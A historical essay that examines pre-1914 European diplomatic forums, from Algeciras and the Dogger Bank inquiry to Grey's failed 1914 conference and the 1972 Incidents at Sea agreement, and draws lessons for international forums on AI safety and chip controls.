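Germany had a respectable legal argument, because an international conference at Madrid in 1880 had dealt with the position of foreigners in Morocco, and Germany traded there. In March 1905, after Japan had defeated France's ally Russia, Kaiser Wilhelm II's yacht stopped at Tangier. A statement from the Kaiser stressed Germany's "altruistic" attachment to Moroccan sovereignty and free commerce, according to 1914-1918 Online's *Moroccan Crises 1905-1911* (2014). Germany then called for an international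 conference, and the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, resigned.

By that point Germany seemed to have disrupted the ties between France and Britain, as *Algeciras Conference (1906)* observes, but its chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, still insisted on the conference. He appears to have wanted to test the strength of the entente and isolate France. *The First Moroccan Crisis 1904-1906* (Anderson, 1930) treats the whole affair as a conflict in European diplomacy and discusses Morocco only where necessary. Germany deliberately linked this dispute to the wider rivalry through alliances.

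Delegates met at Algeciras in Spain in January 1906 to settle who would control Morocco's state bank and who would police its ports. France wanted the leading role in both, while Germany wanted international control. The two governments first tried to agree in private. When they failed, they could only take the disagreement to the whole conference, as The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1906) reported in March. A committee then compared French, German and Moroccan schemes for the bank, the last of which showed signs of German authorship. The committee recognised that a 1904 loan had given France preferential rights, and it proposed a governing council in a European capital to hear appeals.

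Diplomats can manage questions like these, and at Algeciras they did. But the governments also learned something about one another from each question. Nobody knew how far Britain would go for France, and a British assurance wouldn't have settled the matter, since Britain had every reason to sound committed. The conference was a low-risk test because Britain had to take a position in front of everyone on matters too small to fight over. Berlin learned much more about Britain's support for France than about policing from the British stand on the port police. Once the delegates understood this, they found it hard to judge any proposal on its merits. If Britain had backed a sensible German amendment, the French might have feared that it was abandoning them.

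Chong and Hall, in *The Lessons of 1914 for East Asia Today*, describe how insecure governments before the First World War took on greater commitments because they feared losing their allies. France, for example, accepted the risk of a war over the Balkans because it worried that a stronger Russia would lose interest in the alliance. Britain was much less dependent on France in 1906, but it too had a reason to support its partner on questions it might otherwise have left open.

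Only Austria-Hungary and Morocco itself sided with Germany at the conference. Late in March, the Germans accepted an Austrian compromise. Under the terms described in History Learning's *The Algeciras Conference of 1906*, France and Spain would police the ports, and a Swiss inspector would oversee the policing and report to the sultan. Choosing an inspector from a country outside the alliances was a sensible way to keep the policing question separate, but it could not keep the alliances out of the conference itself.

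Jones (2009), in *Algeciras Revisited*, points out that historians have paid little attention to how the Algeciras conference defused a serious crisis through painstaking negotiation, and she considers the international system of 1906 remarkably robust. But she also finds that the conference revealed a tension between the developing alliances and an older "diplomatic imperialism", the custom of settling colonial claims among the powers. A German demand for a share was fairly normal under that custom, but it looked like an attack on the entente within the alliance system.

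Algeciras passes the test of continued work, since the delegates stayed and reached an agreement despite bad relations. It mostly fails the test of findings that don't follow alliances, although Germany's own ally supplied the compromise. Spillover is harder to judge. British and French officers held military talks during the conference, between January and April 1906. *The Straits Trilogy* says this staff work produced an assumption the government could never admit, that the British Army would fight in northern France or Belgium. The crisis, rather than the conference, probably caused those talks, but the conference did nothing to prevent them.

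When the delegates finished, The Spectator (1906) wrote that a conference should leave no party feeling that it had lost, and thought that this one had succeeded. But it also wrote that the great result was that the entente stood "vindicated in the eyes of the world", and Germany, which had asked for the conference, could hardly miss that this meant it had lost.

### From Algeciras to Agadir

London's image of Germany as an enemy hardened soon afterwards. In a memorandum quoted by Chong and Hall, the Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe compared German conduct to that of a "professional blackmailer". Classics of Strategy notes that the Moroccan crisis was one of his chief examples. In the autumn of 1906, however, the Kaiser told Richard Haldane, Britain's war minister, that Delcassé was entirely to blame, and that there would have been no misunderstanding if Britain had explained the entente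 to him earlier. Haldane replied that the Kaiser's own attitude had caused the unease in England.

A year later the alliance route blocked a deal over a railway. German interests were building a line to Bagdad, and Britain wanted control of the section near the Persian Gulf to protect India. At Windsor in November 1907 the Kaiser offered Haldane that control, and he confirmed the offer the next morning. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, welcomed it but insisted on including France and Russia. After arguing late into the night, the Kaiser and his ministers accepted a four-power conference. Weeks later the German government said it would talk only to Britain, arguing that a larger conference would probably fail and worsen Germany's differences with France and Russia. Haldane never learned the real reason, but after Algeciras, German officials might well have hesitated to sit down with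 all three powers.

In 1911 French troops marched on the Moroccan city of Fez. The Swiss inspector oversaw port police and had no say over an army. Haldane had some sympathy with the German reaction, because the march suggested France was claiming more than Germany had agreed to at Algeciras. On 1 July the German gunboat *Panther* arrived at the port of Agadir. Haldane thought sending it "imported either too much or too little", since it looked like a threat and settled nothing. On 21 July David Lloyd George, a senior British minister, answered with a public warning in the City of London.

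Germany wanted French territory in central Africa in exchange for accepting French control of Morocco. This was an ordinary colonial trade, but both sides had staked their prestige on it. In *Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter on his Foreign Policy Goals (1911)*, Germany's foreign secretary told his chancellor that any other solution "would be a defeat to us", and he offered to resign if he didn't get his way. In London, The Spectator (1911) interpreted Agadir as a second attempt to break the entente by boldly testing it. In the same issue, The Spectator (1911) argued that Germany wanted the results of war without fighting one, so firmness from Britain and Russia would keep the peace.

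The threat at Agadir fits a pattern that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera describes in *Three Types of Spirals*, with Wilhelm II as one example. A leader threatens a rival, believing that threats make others compliant. The rival becomes more hostile, and the leader decides that the threat was too mild. A second kind of spiral comes from misunderstanding a rival's interests, as when Wilhelm failed to see that Britain had a vital interest in preventing any one state from dominating the continent. Better information could correct both mistakes, but it wouldn't help in a third kind of spiral, where each state understands the other but can't make itself safe without endangering the other. An AI forum that establishes facts could therefore slow the first two kinds of spiral but not the third.

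The powers settled the Agadir crisis with an exchange. France gave Germany land next to the German colony of Cameroon, and in March 1912 formally made Morocco a protectorate (Falls, *The Panther at Agadir*). Commerce, the official subject of the dispute since 1905, caused no such trouble once the alliances had lost interest in it. On 27 November 1911 a member of the House of Commons asked whether British merchants would have equal trading rights in the land Germany had just acquired. The government began its answer by referring to diplomatic notes from 1885 (Hansard, 1911).

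### The naval talks of 1912

Agadir left resentment in Germany and suspicion in London, and the two governments were also in an expensive naval race. From 1906 to 1912 Britain launched 29 capital ships, the largest class of warship, and Germany launched 17, by a count that Chong and Hall cite. Germany's naval budget roughly doubled and Britain's rose by more than 40%. Many naval strategists of the time thought that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent's had an even chance of winning. Germany launched only 59% as many ships as Britain, so its launches fell short of that ratio despite its heavy spending.

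In January 1912 the Kaiser used the financier Sir Ernest Cassel to propose direct talks between the British and German cabinets. The British cabinet sent Haldane to Berlin in February. Before he left, Haldane (1912) wrote to ask Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, how many more ships and how much more money Britain would need if Germany adopted its planned naval law. During Haldane's mission, the Kaiser spoke publicly of strengthening Germany's forces, and Churchill responded with a speech that called the German fleet a luxury.

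Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in return for limits on the German fleet. According to an account from the International Churchill Society (2015), a naval agreement by itself seemed within reach, but Britain refused to promise "benevolent neutrality" if a war were forced on Germany. Under that wording, someone would have had to decide whether Germany had been forced into a war or had provoked it. The promise would also have threatened the entente. Grey and Haldane were willing to assure Germany that Britain would not join in aggression against it, but they would not promise to stand aside while Germany crushed France.

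The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, dropped a demand for absolute neutrality and asked instead for a pledge that depended on who was the aggressor. The British cabinet then agreed on a formula that went about as far towards neutrality as ministers were prepared to go. On 18 March Bethmann Hollweg rejected it as worthless for his purpose, and the talks failed.

Germany's demand for British neutrality blocked the agreement through bargaining, much as in Sebenius's warning that an added issue can destroy a possible deal. It's less clear that a deal was possible without that demand. Britain saw neutrality as an addition to the naval talks, but Germany wanted it in return for limiting its fleet and would otherwise have gained little beyond the money it saved. Naval limits were also harder to agree on than the Churchill Society's account suggests. When Haldane brought home the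 draft naval law the Germans had given him, the Admiralty was shocked at how much larger the planned expansion was than it had expected.

Ships and neutrality were also linked by shared subject matter, because the number of ships Britain needed depended on whose navies it might have to fight. *The Straits Trilogy* describes an unacknowledged understanding in which France would protect British interests in the Mediterranean while Britain protected France's northern coast. A British promise of neutrality would have undercut that arrangement. Even negotiators who did not want to bargain across issues would have had trouble discussing ships for long without discussing allies. AI negotiators could easily have the same trouble if they tried to limit the training of dangerous models without discussing chips.

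Germany went ahead with the law. A 1912 British memorandum for Canada's prime minister, reproduced in the forum thread *I have found the Most Perfectly British Thing Ever*, estimated that the German fleet of 1920 would have 41 battleships, 20 large cruisers and 72 submarines. That fleet would need 101,500 men and cost £23 million a year, compared with 25,000 men and £6 million for an earlier fleet.

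The naval race nevertheless eased without a treaty. Seligmann (2024), in *Britannia Victorious?*, describes reports by Watson, a British observer who thought Britain's evident determination had discredited the Germans pressing for a still larger fleet. This was one person's impression, but Chong and Hall also conclude that Germany had accepted British naval supremacy by summer 1914 and that relations were improving. Germany had refused to sign an agreement without a promise of British neutrality, but it may have come to accept roughly what Britain wanted because it couldn't win the race.

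### What each settlement did to the next one

None of these crises led to war at the time, but Chong and Hall argue that the damage accumulated, because each crisis changed what leaders believed they could give up in the next.

Grievances built up because the settlements left the underlying tensions in place. The second Moroccan crisis came closer to war than the first, although Morocco had become no more valuable. The historian Eugenia Kiesling explains that the repetition was a further insult to France. Minor incidents, such as a dispute about how France had treated German deserters from its Foreign Legion, began to provoke threats, mainly because of mistrust.

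Positions also hardened on both sides. In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed the formerly Ottoman territory of Bosnia and Herzegovina. Russia and Serbia objected, but backed down when Germany threatened to support its ally. The Austrian foreign minister called this a textbook example of how strength gets results. Russia resolved never to suffer such a humiliation again and began strengthening its army. France also built up its forces after the Moroccan crises. Many saw those crises as German defeats, and in 1914 the Kaiser reportedly insisted that this time he would not give in.

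Winners and losers both learned to hold out for more, which can make each crisis harder to settle than the last. If two states are dividing something worth 100 and each would initially settle for 35, they have 30 to bargain over. If both raise their minimum by 10 after every crisis, the loser to avoid another defeat and the winner because firmness worked, only 10 is left after the first crisis. After the second, the minimums add up to 110, so no settlement can satisfy both. A forum could therefore handle each dispute competently and still face a harder one next time.

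Domestic politics made retreat harder. Chong and Hall describe how governments in Germany and Russia encouraged nationalist movements that then punished them for compromising. Bethmann Hollweg later blamed the "need for little prestige successes" for a policy that had simultaneously challenged Russia over Turkey, France over Morocco and Britain over the navy. In Dreyer's model, two rivals accumulate issues with each other, whereas Germany was accumulating them with three powers that had growing reasons to cooperate with one another.

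By contrast, the last effect Chong and Hall describe is that Europeans grew confident diplomats could contain the next crisis, because they had contained so many before. The French socialist Jean Jaurès observed that Europe had almost stopped believing in the threat of war. If that's right, a forum's successes can add to the danger by making governments careless. Grey's first response in July 1914 was indeed to propose another joint meeting of the powers.

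This argument has the same weakness as Dreyer's, because Chong and Hall drew their lessons from a period that they knew had ended in war. Repeated crises that made leaders more careful wouldn't appear in such a sample. The claim that crises both harden leaders and make them complacent is also hard to test, because it fits leaders who stand firm after a crisis as well as those who fail to take the next one seriously. The evidence for hardening is stronger, because governments changed their military budgets as well as their language.

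### The dispute over the 1914 analogy

Chong and Hall take lessons from the period but reject the comparison many analysts make between today's China and imperial Germany, and between the United States and Britain, partly because of geography. Germany lay between France and Russia, and Russia's army of 1.5 million was already twice the size of Germany's. Britain depended on the sea for its food, so a hostile fleet nearby threatened its survival. China has no neighbour that threatens it as Russia threatened Germany, and it is far from able to blockade or invade the American mainland.

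Technology and ideas have changed as well. Nuclear weapons make it close to suicidal for one great power to try to conquer another. Many European leaders before 1914 believed that only the fittest nations would survive, and great powers competed for colonies that only one of them could own. Chong and Hall also deny that naval rivalry led directly to war, since British-German relations were improving when war came. They worry that the analogy itself distorts judgement, because people who expect China to behave like the Kaiser's Germany will read ordinary disagreements as steps towards war. In Dreyer's terms, the analogy gives these people an enemy image of China in advance.

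The historian Kate Epstein has a different objection, that the naval history behind the comparison is out of date. Much of it goes back to Arthur Marder, who had four weeks in the Admiralty's records in 1938, could not see everything he wanted and had to cite his sources vaguely. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert have since worked from far more evidence. They find that the Admiralty never abandoned the empire's defence to concentrate on Germany, and that it saw France and Russia as equal or greater threats for longer than Marder thought. Epstein is certain that Marder was wrong, but says it remains to be seen whether Sumida and Lambert are right.

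Her criticism weakens the idea that the ships each country launched dominated British planning, though it doesn't change their number. It also weakens any simple lesson from the Haldane mission. Lambert argues that the Admiralty expected to preserve Britain's power through British control over the infrastructure of world trade. If that is right, American control over advanced chips may be a closer parallel to British policy than any fleet, and the spread of disputes through shared subject matter would deserve the most attention.

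One of Chong and Hall's objections is weaker now than it was in 2014. They argued that China benefited greatly from open markets and that negotiators had replaced gunboats in securing access to them. Countries still negotiate for access, but American chip controls have since made those markets less open. Chong and Hall's points about geography and nuclear weapons have held up much better.

Those points mostly concern whether a great-power rivalry will end in a major war, and they offer less reassurance that disputes won't spread. Chong and Hall themselves saw separate maritime quarrels in Asia starting to overlap and draw in more countries, while governments neglected ways of managing crises. Nuclear deterrence leaves room for such crises, and one that never came close to war could still turn a vote on whether an AI model is dangerous into a test of who stands with whom, as happened with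 the port police at Algeciras.

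## Disputes that were kept separate in Europe before 1914

The governments that treated the Moroccan port police as a test of loyalty also settled other disputes in the same years without letting them spread. One began when Russian warships killed British fishermen, and it should have been much harder to contain than the dispute over the port police.

### The Dogger Bank inquiry

In October 1904 Russia was at war with Japan, Britain's ally, and the Russian Baltic fleet was sailing to the Far East. Its commander, Vice-Admiral Rojdestvensky, had heard reports of Japanese torpedo boats off Norway. On the evening of 21 October a Russian transport that had fallen behind with engine trouble fired on a Swedish ship, then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it "on all sides". Rojdestvensky calculated that the attackers could catch him at about one in the morning. At about that time his battleships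 met some thirty trawlers from Hull near the Dogger Bank, a North Sea fishing ground, and fired for ten to twelve minutes. They sank one trawler, killed two men, wounded six, and hit one of their own cruisers.

British Sea Fishing's *The Dogger Bank Incident* describes crowds protesting in Trafalgar Square and British warships shadowing the Russian fleet. Alliances helped to contain the dispute. France had a strong reason to prevent a war because it was Russia's ally and had signed the Entente Cordiale with Britain only six months earlier. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* recounts that France suggested an international commission of inquiry, a procedure introduced by the Hague Convention of 1899, and that Britain and Russia accepted.

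The convention recommended such commissions for disagreements about facts that touched neither honour nor vital interests, and it left governments free to decide what to do about the findings. The fishermen's deaths were therefore an unpromising subject for a commission, yet Britain and Russia gave theirs a wider task than the convention described. The *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (UK Treaty Series, 1904), signed on 25 November, required the commissioners to report on all the circumstances, who was responsible and the degree of blame.

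The commission had five members, all senior naval officers. Britain and Russia appointed one each and asked France and the United States to do the same. Those four then picked an Austrian admiral as the fifth. The commissioners decided everything by majority, so neither party had a veto. Britain and Russia promised to supply evidence, but only as far as each found possible.

The commissioners reported on 26 February 1905, and the American ambassador in London forwarded the full text to Washington (Choate, 1905, *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*). The majority found that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, that opening fire was "not justifiable", and that Admiral Rojdestvensky was responsible. The Russian commissioner dissented, and the report includes his conviction that hostile vessels had provoked the fire. All five agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile and that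 Rojdestvensky had personally done all he could to stop his ships from firing on boats he recognised as trawlers. They admitted that they did not know, among other things, why the firing to port had continued.

The majority also regretted that the admiral had sailed on through the Strait of Dover without telling anyone that the trawlers needed help. Australia made a similar complaint about late disclosure in 2026. Yet the report ended by stating that none of this discredited "the military qualities or the humanity" of the admiral or his men. That was an odd thing to write about an officer whose ships had shelled fishing boats by mistake, and it was probably included to make the report easier for Russia to accept. In New Zealand, the Cromwell Argus' *The Dogger Bank Verdict* (1905) called the result a fair attempt to "split the difference". Russia accepted the report and paid Britain about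 $300,000, although the declaration had not mentioned compensation.

The commission does well on the test of whether findings cut across alliances. The report names only the Russian member as dissenting from the main finding, so the French admiral apparently joined a judgement against Russia, France's ally. The British admiral signed statements in Rojdestvensky's favour. The commission also kept working while Russia was at war with Japan, Britain's ally.

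### The deserters of Casablanca

Another dispute began in French-occupied Casablanca, Morocco, on 25 September 1908, when the German consulate tried to put six deserters from the French Foreign Legion on a German ship. Three of them were German. French soldiers seized all six at the port, threatened the consulate's staff with a revolver and beat its Moroccan guard.

Both governments were willing to arbitrate, but Bülow, the German chancellor, wanted a French apology first. According to The Spectator (1909), this demand nearly caused a European war. Bülow dropped the demand after France published a report on the incident, so some of the evidence had influenced the dispute before any tribunal existed. On 10 November the two governments agreed to arbitrate, and they signed the terms two weeks later.

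The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Compromis of Arbitration* (1908) sets out those terms. The tribunal could decide only the questions of fact and law arising from the events at Casablanca, and then what should happen to the arrested men. Each government chose two arbitrators, only one of whom could be its own national. France chose a Frenchman and a Briton, and Germany chose a German and an Italian, so each side's foreign arbitrator came from a friendly country. The four then chose a Swede, Hjalmar Hammarskjöld, as umpire. Written arguments were due in February and April 1909, and the tribunal met in May.

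The arbitration continued during the Bosnian crisis, which ended in March 1909 with Germany's threat to Russia. In February, France and Germany also reached a separate agreement on Morocco, which recognised France's special political interests there and promised Germany equal treatment in commerce. The agreement suggests that both governments wanted calm, which makes it harder to judge how much the tribunal itself contributed.

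Two legal rules conflicted in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Deserters of Casablanca* (1909). European consuls in Morocco normally had jurisdiction over their own nationals, while an occupying army normally had jurisdiction over its own soldiers. The arbitrators declined to rank the rules in general, but held that the army's claim came first here because the deserters had never left ground that French forces controlled. The consulate therefore had no right to protect even the three Germans, though the arbitrators did not hold this mistake against the consul because the law was so unsettled.

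The arbitrators blamed the German consul's secretary for a "grave and manifest error" in trying to ship out the men who weren't German. They called it an unintentional mistake that the consul had signed a safe-conduct for six people without reading it. They found that the French soldiers should have respected the consulate's protection as far as possible, for example by leaving the Germans there until jurisdiction was settled, and that nothing had justified the revolver or the continued beating. They refused to give an opinion on the Foreign Legion or its use in Morocco, the subject closest to the rivalry between the two countries.

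The Spectator complained of "manifest illogicalities" and quoted a correspondent who thought the award was a compromise rather than a statement of law. Both criticisms seem fair, but the award's inconsistency was useful. France won the main legal point and kept the prisoners, while Germany could tell its public that the tribunal had faulted French soldiers and excused the German consul. A military court later sentenced the prisoners to between five and ten years, as the Ashburton Guardian's *Morocco* (1909) reported.

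The award settled the incident but not the contest over Morocco. Kiderlen-Wächter, who signed the arbitration agreement for Germany, was foreign secretary during the Agadir crisis less than three years later. This time he thought Germany's prestige was at stake, and he showed no interest in arbitration.

### Wireless and safety at sea

The Casablanca and Dogger Bank disputes each concerned a single incident, whereas wireless telegraphy required lasting rules. It mattered for rescue, profit and war at once, much as AI does now.

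Guglielmo Marconi's company supplied equipment to the British and Italian navies, and its operators refused to exchange messages with rival makers' sets, which gave shipowners a strong reason to buy from Marconi. Historians often repeat a story that a Marconi shore station turned away a telegram from the Kaiser's brother in 1902 because his ship carried a competitor's apparatus. Lykkebo's study of Denmark's part in the negotiations, *Kampen om inter-kommunikation*, describes how the German state then openly backed a competitor, Telefunken, founded in 1903.

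In August 1903 Germany invited eight other delegations to Berlin. The minutes, in *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), show that the German chairman attacked Marconi's arrangement with Lloyd's, whose shore stations did not answer ships using other systems. He wanted a rule requiring stations to exchange messages with ships whatever equipment the ships carried. Britain replied that it had no legal power to impose this, and Italy said it had contracts with Marconi.

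Priority for ships in distress, by contrast, began as a side question in the German draft, and the delegates passed that article without comment. They exempted government stations from most of the rules but required them to obey the one on distress calls and another against interfering with other stations. Of these two rules, Britain entered a reservation only on the interference rule, as it applied to government stations. Seven delegations signed the final protocol, and Britain and Italy attached separate declarations.

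The next conference was due to meet in 1904, but the Russo-Japanese War and other problems delayed it for two years. Lykkebo thinks many governments welcomed the delay because it gave some contracts with Marconi time to expire and diplomats time to work behind the scenes.

Tower (1906), in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*, reports that 26 countries finally met in Berlin that October and discussed 101 amendments in a month. They accepted the duty to exchange messages between ship and shore, but let governments exempt particular shore stations if they opened others that served everybody. The American delegates, including Tower, then demanded the same duty between ships, and a British delegate promised to fight them "tooth and nail".

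Britain later offered to accept a rule requiring ships to exchange messages about saving life and property, and Germany proposed adding messages about navigation. Either proposal would have separated safety from Marconi's business. The Americans rejected both because they wanted free exchange of all messages, and most of the conference came to agree with them. Britain then nearly withdrew. The delegates kept it in by moving the requirement for ships to exchange all messages into an optional supplementary agreement. Britain, Italy and four other countries did not sign it.

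The sides at the Berlin conference did not match the alliances. Germany had hardly any support at Algeciras earlier in 1906, but in Berlin France and Russia signed the supplementary agreement with it. Italy, Germany's ally, did not sign, and neither did Britain. Private contracts explain much of the split. They made agreement harder, but they also meant that a country's vote on wireless equipment was little guide to which side it would take in a war.

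Historians still disagree about whose interests Britain was defending. Lykkebo reports that Daniel Headrick and others think Britain backed Marconi's attempt at a monopoly, partly to secure its own communications. Elisabeth Bruton argues that the navy's need for secrecy determined Britain's position. Lykkebo objects that Britain's excuse of having no wireless law was weak, because no other country at the 1903 conference had one either. She also found that Britain tried to win over several small states before the 1906 conference, which would have given Marconi some advantage. The reservation about government stations fits Bruton's view better. If historians with archives from both sides of the North Sea can't separate the commercial motive from the military one, the other delegates in Berlin had little chance of doing so.

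The treaty left navies and armies free to run their own stations as they wished, except that they too had to answer distress calls and avoid disturbing other stations as far as possible. A warship could keep its codes and equipment secret but still had to answer a distress call from a sinking liner. Answering revealed very little about either, and any country's ship might be the next to sink.

According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the regulations annexed to the 1906 treaty grew into today's Radio Regulations. A 1912 conference in London extended the general duty to exchange messages so that it also covered messages between ships. The sinking of the *Titanic* that April led to another conference, where Britain, Germany and other maritime states signed the first convention on the safety of life at sea on 20 January 1914. It dealt with lifeboats, wireless equipment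 and watches for ice. The convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but by then most of the signatories were at war.

### The ambassadors in London

The London conference of 1912 and 1913 dealt with a much larger dispute. In October 1912 Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire and overran most of its land in Europe. Austria-Hungary refused to let Serbia gain a port on the Adriatic, and Russia supported Serbia. According to an early history, *The Immediate Causes of the Great War*, the two alliances leaned towards opposite sides in the Balkans.

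Sass, in *WWI Centennial*, describes two parallel conferences that opened in London on 17 December 1912. The countries at war negotiated in the first. In the second, Grey met the ambassadors of the other five great powers until August 1913. They agreed that Albania should be autonomous and that Serbia should have commercial access to the sea instead of its own port. Austria-Hungary and Serbia could both accept this, since it kept Serbia off the coast but let it export its goods.

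The hardest test was Scutari, a city that the ambassadors assigned to Albania while Montenegro was besieging it. The siege lasted 183 days, according to 1914-1918-online. Montenegro took the city anyway in April 1913 and left in May only because the powers pressured it.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (Wilton, 2014) quotes a speech in which Grey told the House of Commons that the object had been "to localise the war". He said that if nobody touched Constantinople, the Straits or Asiatic Turkey, the combatants could fight out the rest themselves, but that the great powers first had to agree among themselves.

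Wilton, a diplomat who worked in Kosovo, argues that the ambassadors answered the wrong question. None of their governments had soldiers in the fighting, and the Albanians whose borders they were drawing had no formal role. While the ambassadors negotiated, Serbia and Greece were making the agreement that shaped the second Balkan war, which broke out in June 1913. Wilton concedes that the focus on the great powers looks prudent given the outbreak of the First World War a year later.

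The conference kept two alliances from fighting over the Balkans for about a year and a half. It did less to keep their rivalry out of the dispute itself, and small states bore the consequences. In October 1913 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum to remove its troops from Albania. Serbia obeyed within days, and Austria-Hungary learned that an ultimatum could work faster than a conference.

### Whether procedure or willingness did the work

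These forums gave governments time. The Dogger Bank commission reported four months after the shooting, the Casablanca tribunal ruled eight months after the arrests, and the wireless treaty came three years after the first conference. Each forum also avoided the most dangerous related subject. The admirals in Paris did not judge Russia's war with Japan, and the wireless delegates left naval stations mostly alone. Leaving out that subject matters more than choosing a small question, since the future of Albania was not a small one.

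The two forums that dealt with incidents were free to find fault and did, but without dishonouring those they blamed. This mattered because a government can pay for a mistake more easily than it can admit to a disgrace. One forum held Rojdestvensky responsible for an unjustified attack but still regarded him as a humane officer. The other found that the German consul had no right to protect the deserters but had committed no offence by trying.

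It is hard to tell whether any of this procedure was necessary, because governments agreed to discuss all of these disputes. They may have chosen a forum because they had already decided against war. Russia was poorly placed to fight Britain and Japan at the same time, and Bülow dropped his demand for an apology before a tribunal existed.

Still, even willing governments found it difficult to settle directly in both incidents. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a government would lose 5 from a war, 6 in prestige from giving way to its rival, and 3 from accepting a commission's finding. It would accept the finding, but would fight if there were no commission. The commission therefore prevents a war, but only because the government already regards war as a loss. If the government expected to gain 2 from a war, it would refuse the commission, however well designed.

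Russia's behaviour after the Dogger Bank report fits the first situation. Its own commissioner had rejected the main finding, which gave the government an excuse to do the same, but Russia still paid. This is reasonable evidence that the finding made payment easier, although Russia was losing a war at the time and had little desire for another dispute.

### The conference that did not meet

By July 1914 the procedures were familiar, and some of the people involved had used them. After the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne was assassinated, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. Serbia accepted most of the demands and offered to refer the rest of the dispute to the Hague tribunal or to the great powers, but Austria-Hungary broke off relations.

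On 26 July Grey telegraphed Paris, Berlin and Rome to propose that their ambassadors join him in a conference at once. He also wanted Austria-Hungary, Russia and Serbia to suspend military operations while it met. He explained the plan to the House of Commons the next day (Hansard, *Austria and Servia*). He said that Britain, France, Germany and Italy had no direct interest in Serbia, and that the co-operation of all four was essential. He had not consulted the other three first because there was no time. Germany favoured mediation between Austria-Hungary and Russia in principle, but had not yet replied to the conference proposal.

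Germany rejected Grey's scheme. Its ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, liked the idea, but Bethmann Hollweg never seriously considered it, according to The National Archives' *Sir Edward Grey's doomed quest*. The German government held that Austria-Hungary and Serbia should settle the matter alone. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, two days after Grey's telegrams. The forum had no fixed membership, staff or meeting date, so it could exist only if the governments agreed to create it again.

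Germany's refusal had some logic. The four powers were neutral only in the sense that none of them had a quarrel with Serbia. Germany and Italy were Austria-Hungary's allies, and France was Russia's. Germany could also expect to be outvoted, as it had been at Algeciras, and pressed to restrain the one ally it could count on. No great power in 1914 was in the position France had been in during the Dogger Bank dispute, when it had friends on both sides and badly wanted a settlement.

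Delay had also become riskier for Germany. Chong and Hall explain that Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could fully mobilize, and that new Russian railways, built with French loans, were reducing the time available. A four-month inquiry had suited everyone in 1904, but by 1914 German generals would have seen four months of talks as an advantage for Russia if Russian preparations continued.

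Grey may also have shared the overconfidence that Chong and Hall describe. If the success in London led him to expect another conference to work, he had less reason to act in the first weeks after the assassination, when governments had more options. His confidence may also have led him to underestimate the danger of Russian mobilisation. This can't be proved, since nobody knows whether earlier British warnings would have changed minds in Vienna or Berlin.

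### What had restrained the powers

If a forum needs governments that prefer to avoid war, it matters why they had that preference and why it weakened. Europe's great powers avoided war with one another for more than forty years after 1871. In *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, the historian William Mulligan (2026) attributes much of this to trade and finance, because leaders feared that a major war would cut off supplies and markets, ruin the banks and cause upheaval at home.

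The same ties gave governments ways to compete without armies, through loans, trade treaties and control of shipping and telegraph lines. Britain and France were best at this. Germany had a strong industrial economy but was vulnerable to financial shocks, and Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia could not secure their vital interests by economic means. Between autumn 1911 and spring 1914, leaders in all four countries responded to setbacks with military build-ups, colonial war or ultimatums, and other states responded with their own military measures. Mulligan doesn't think any of these leaders wanted a general war.

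His dates match most of the record. The Dogger Bank inquiry, the Casablanca award and the first wireless treaty all came before the change. The London conference reached agreement in the middle of it, so the change did not make agreement impossible. It may, however, explain why the agreement lasted so briefly.

Chong and Hall cite the political scientist Paul Papayoanou, who takes a different view. He argues that economic ties restrained Britain but had little effect on Germany, because Germany's political system favoured aggressive interests. But that system was much the same in 1908, when Germany dropped its demand for an apology and went to arbitration. Unlike Papayoanou's argument, Mulligan's account explains why German policy changed.

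As Britain and France competed more successfully through loans and trade, their rivals could hope to gain less by the same methods, and force became more attractive to them. American chip controls are also an economic instrument. If they worked well enough to convince Chinese leaders that China could not keep up peacefully, they might weaken its interest in maintaining a safety forum.

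## Forums between rival states since 1945

In July 1914 the great powers would have had to set up Grey's proposed conference from scratch during a crisis. After 1945 rival states set up forums with written rules and regular meetings, so when a crisis came they only had to decide whether to keep attending. The outcomes ranged widely across five well-known cases, covering warships, Antarctica, rivers, the Arctic and the climate.

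### The navies that kept meeting

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped into each other, and aircraft made threatening passes over the other side's ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The heads of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, ships must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, and ships spying on the other fleet must keep a safe distance. The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either navy, but it benefited both sides by lowering the risk that a collision would start a war.

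The agreement's hardest test came in 1980, four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the USS *Harlan County* went to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents followed. The annual review was due to begin in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already considered postponing it because of Afghanistan, and the head of the US Navy then considered a delay too.

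A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked the Americans out of postponing the review. He argued that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was where the United States was supposed to complain about violations, so this was the worst time to skip it. The Americans went to Moscow but turned down the lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their Soviet hosts were offended and kept saying that it wasn't the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan. The plainer format lasted for years. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they went to a home and garden store in Virginia.

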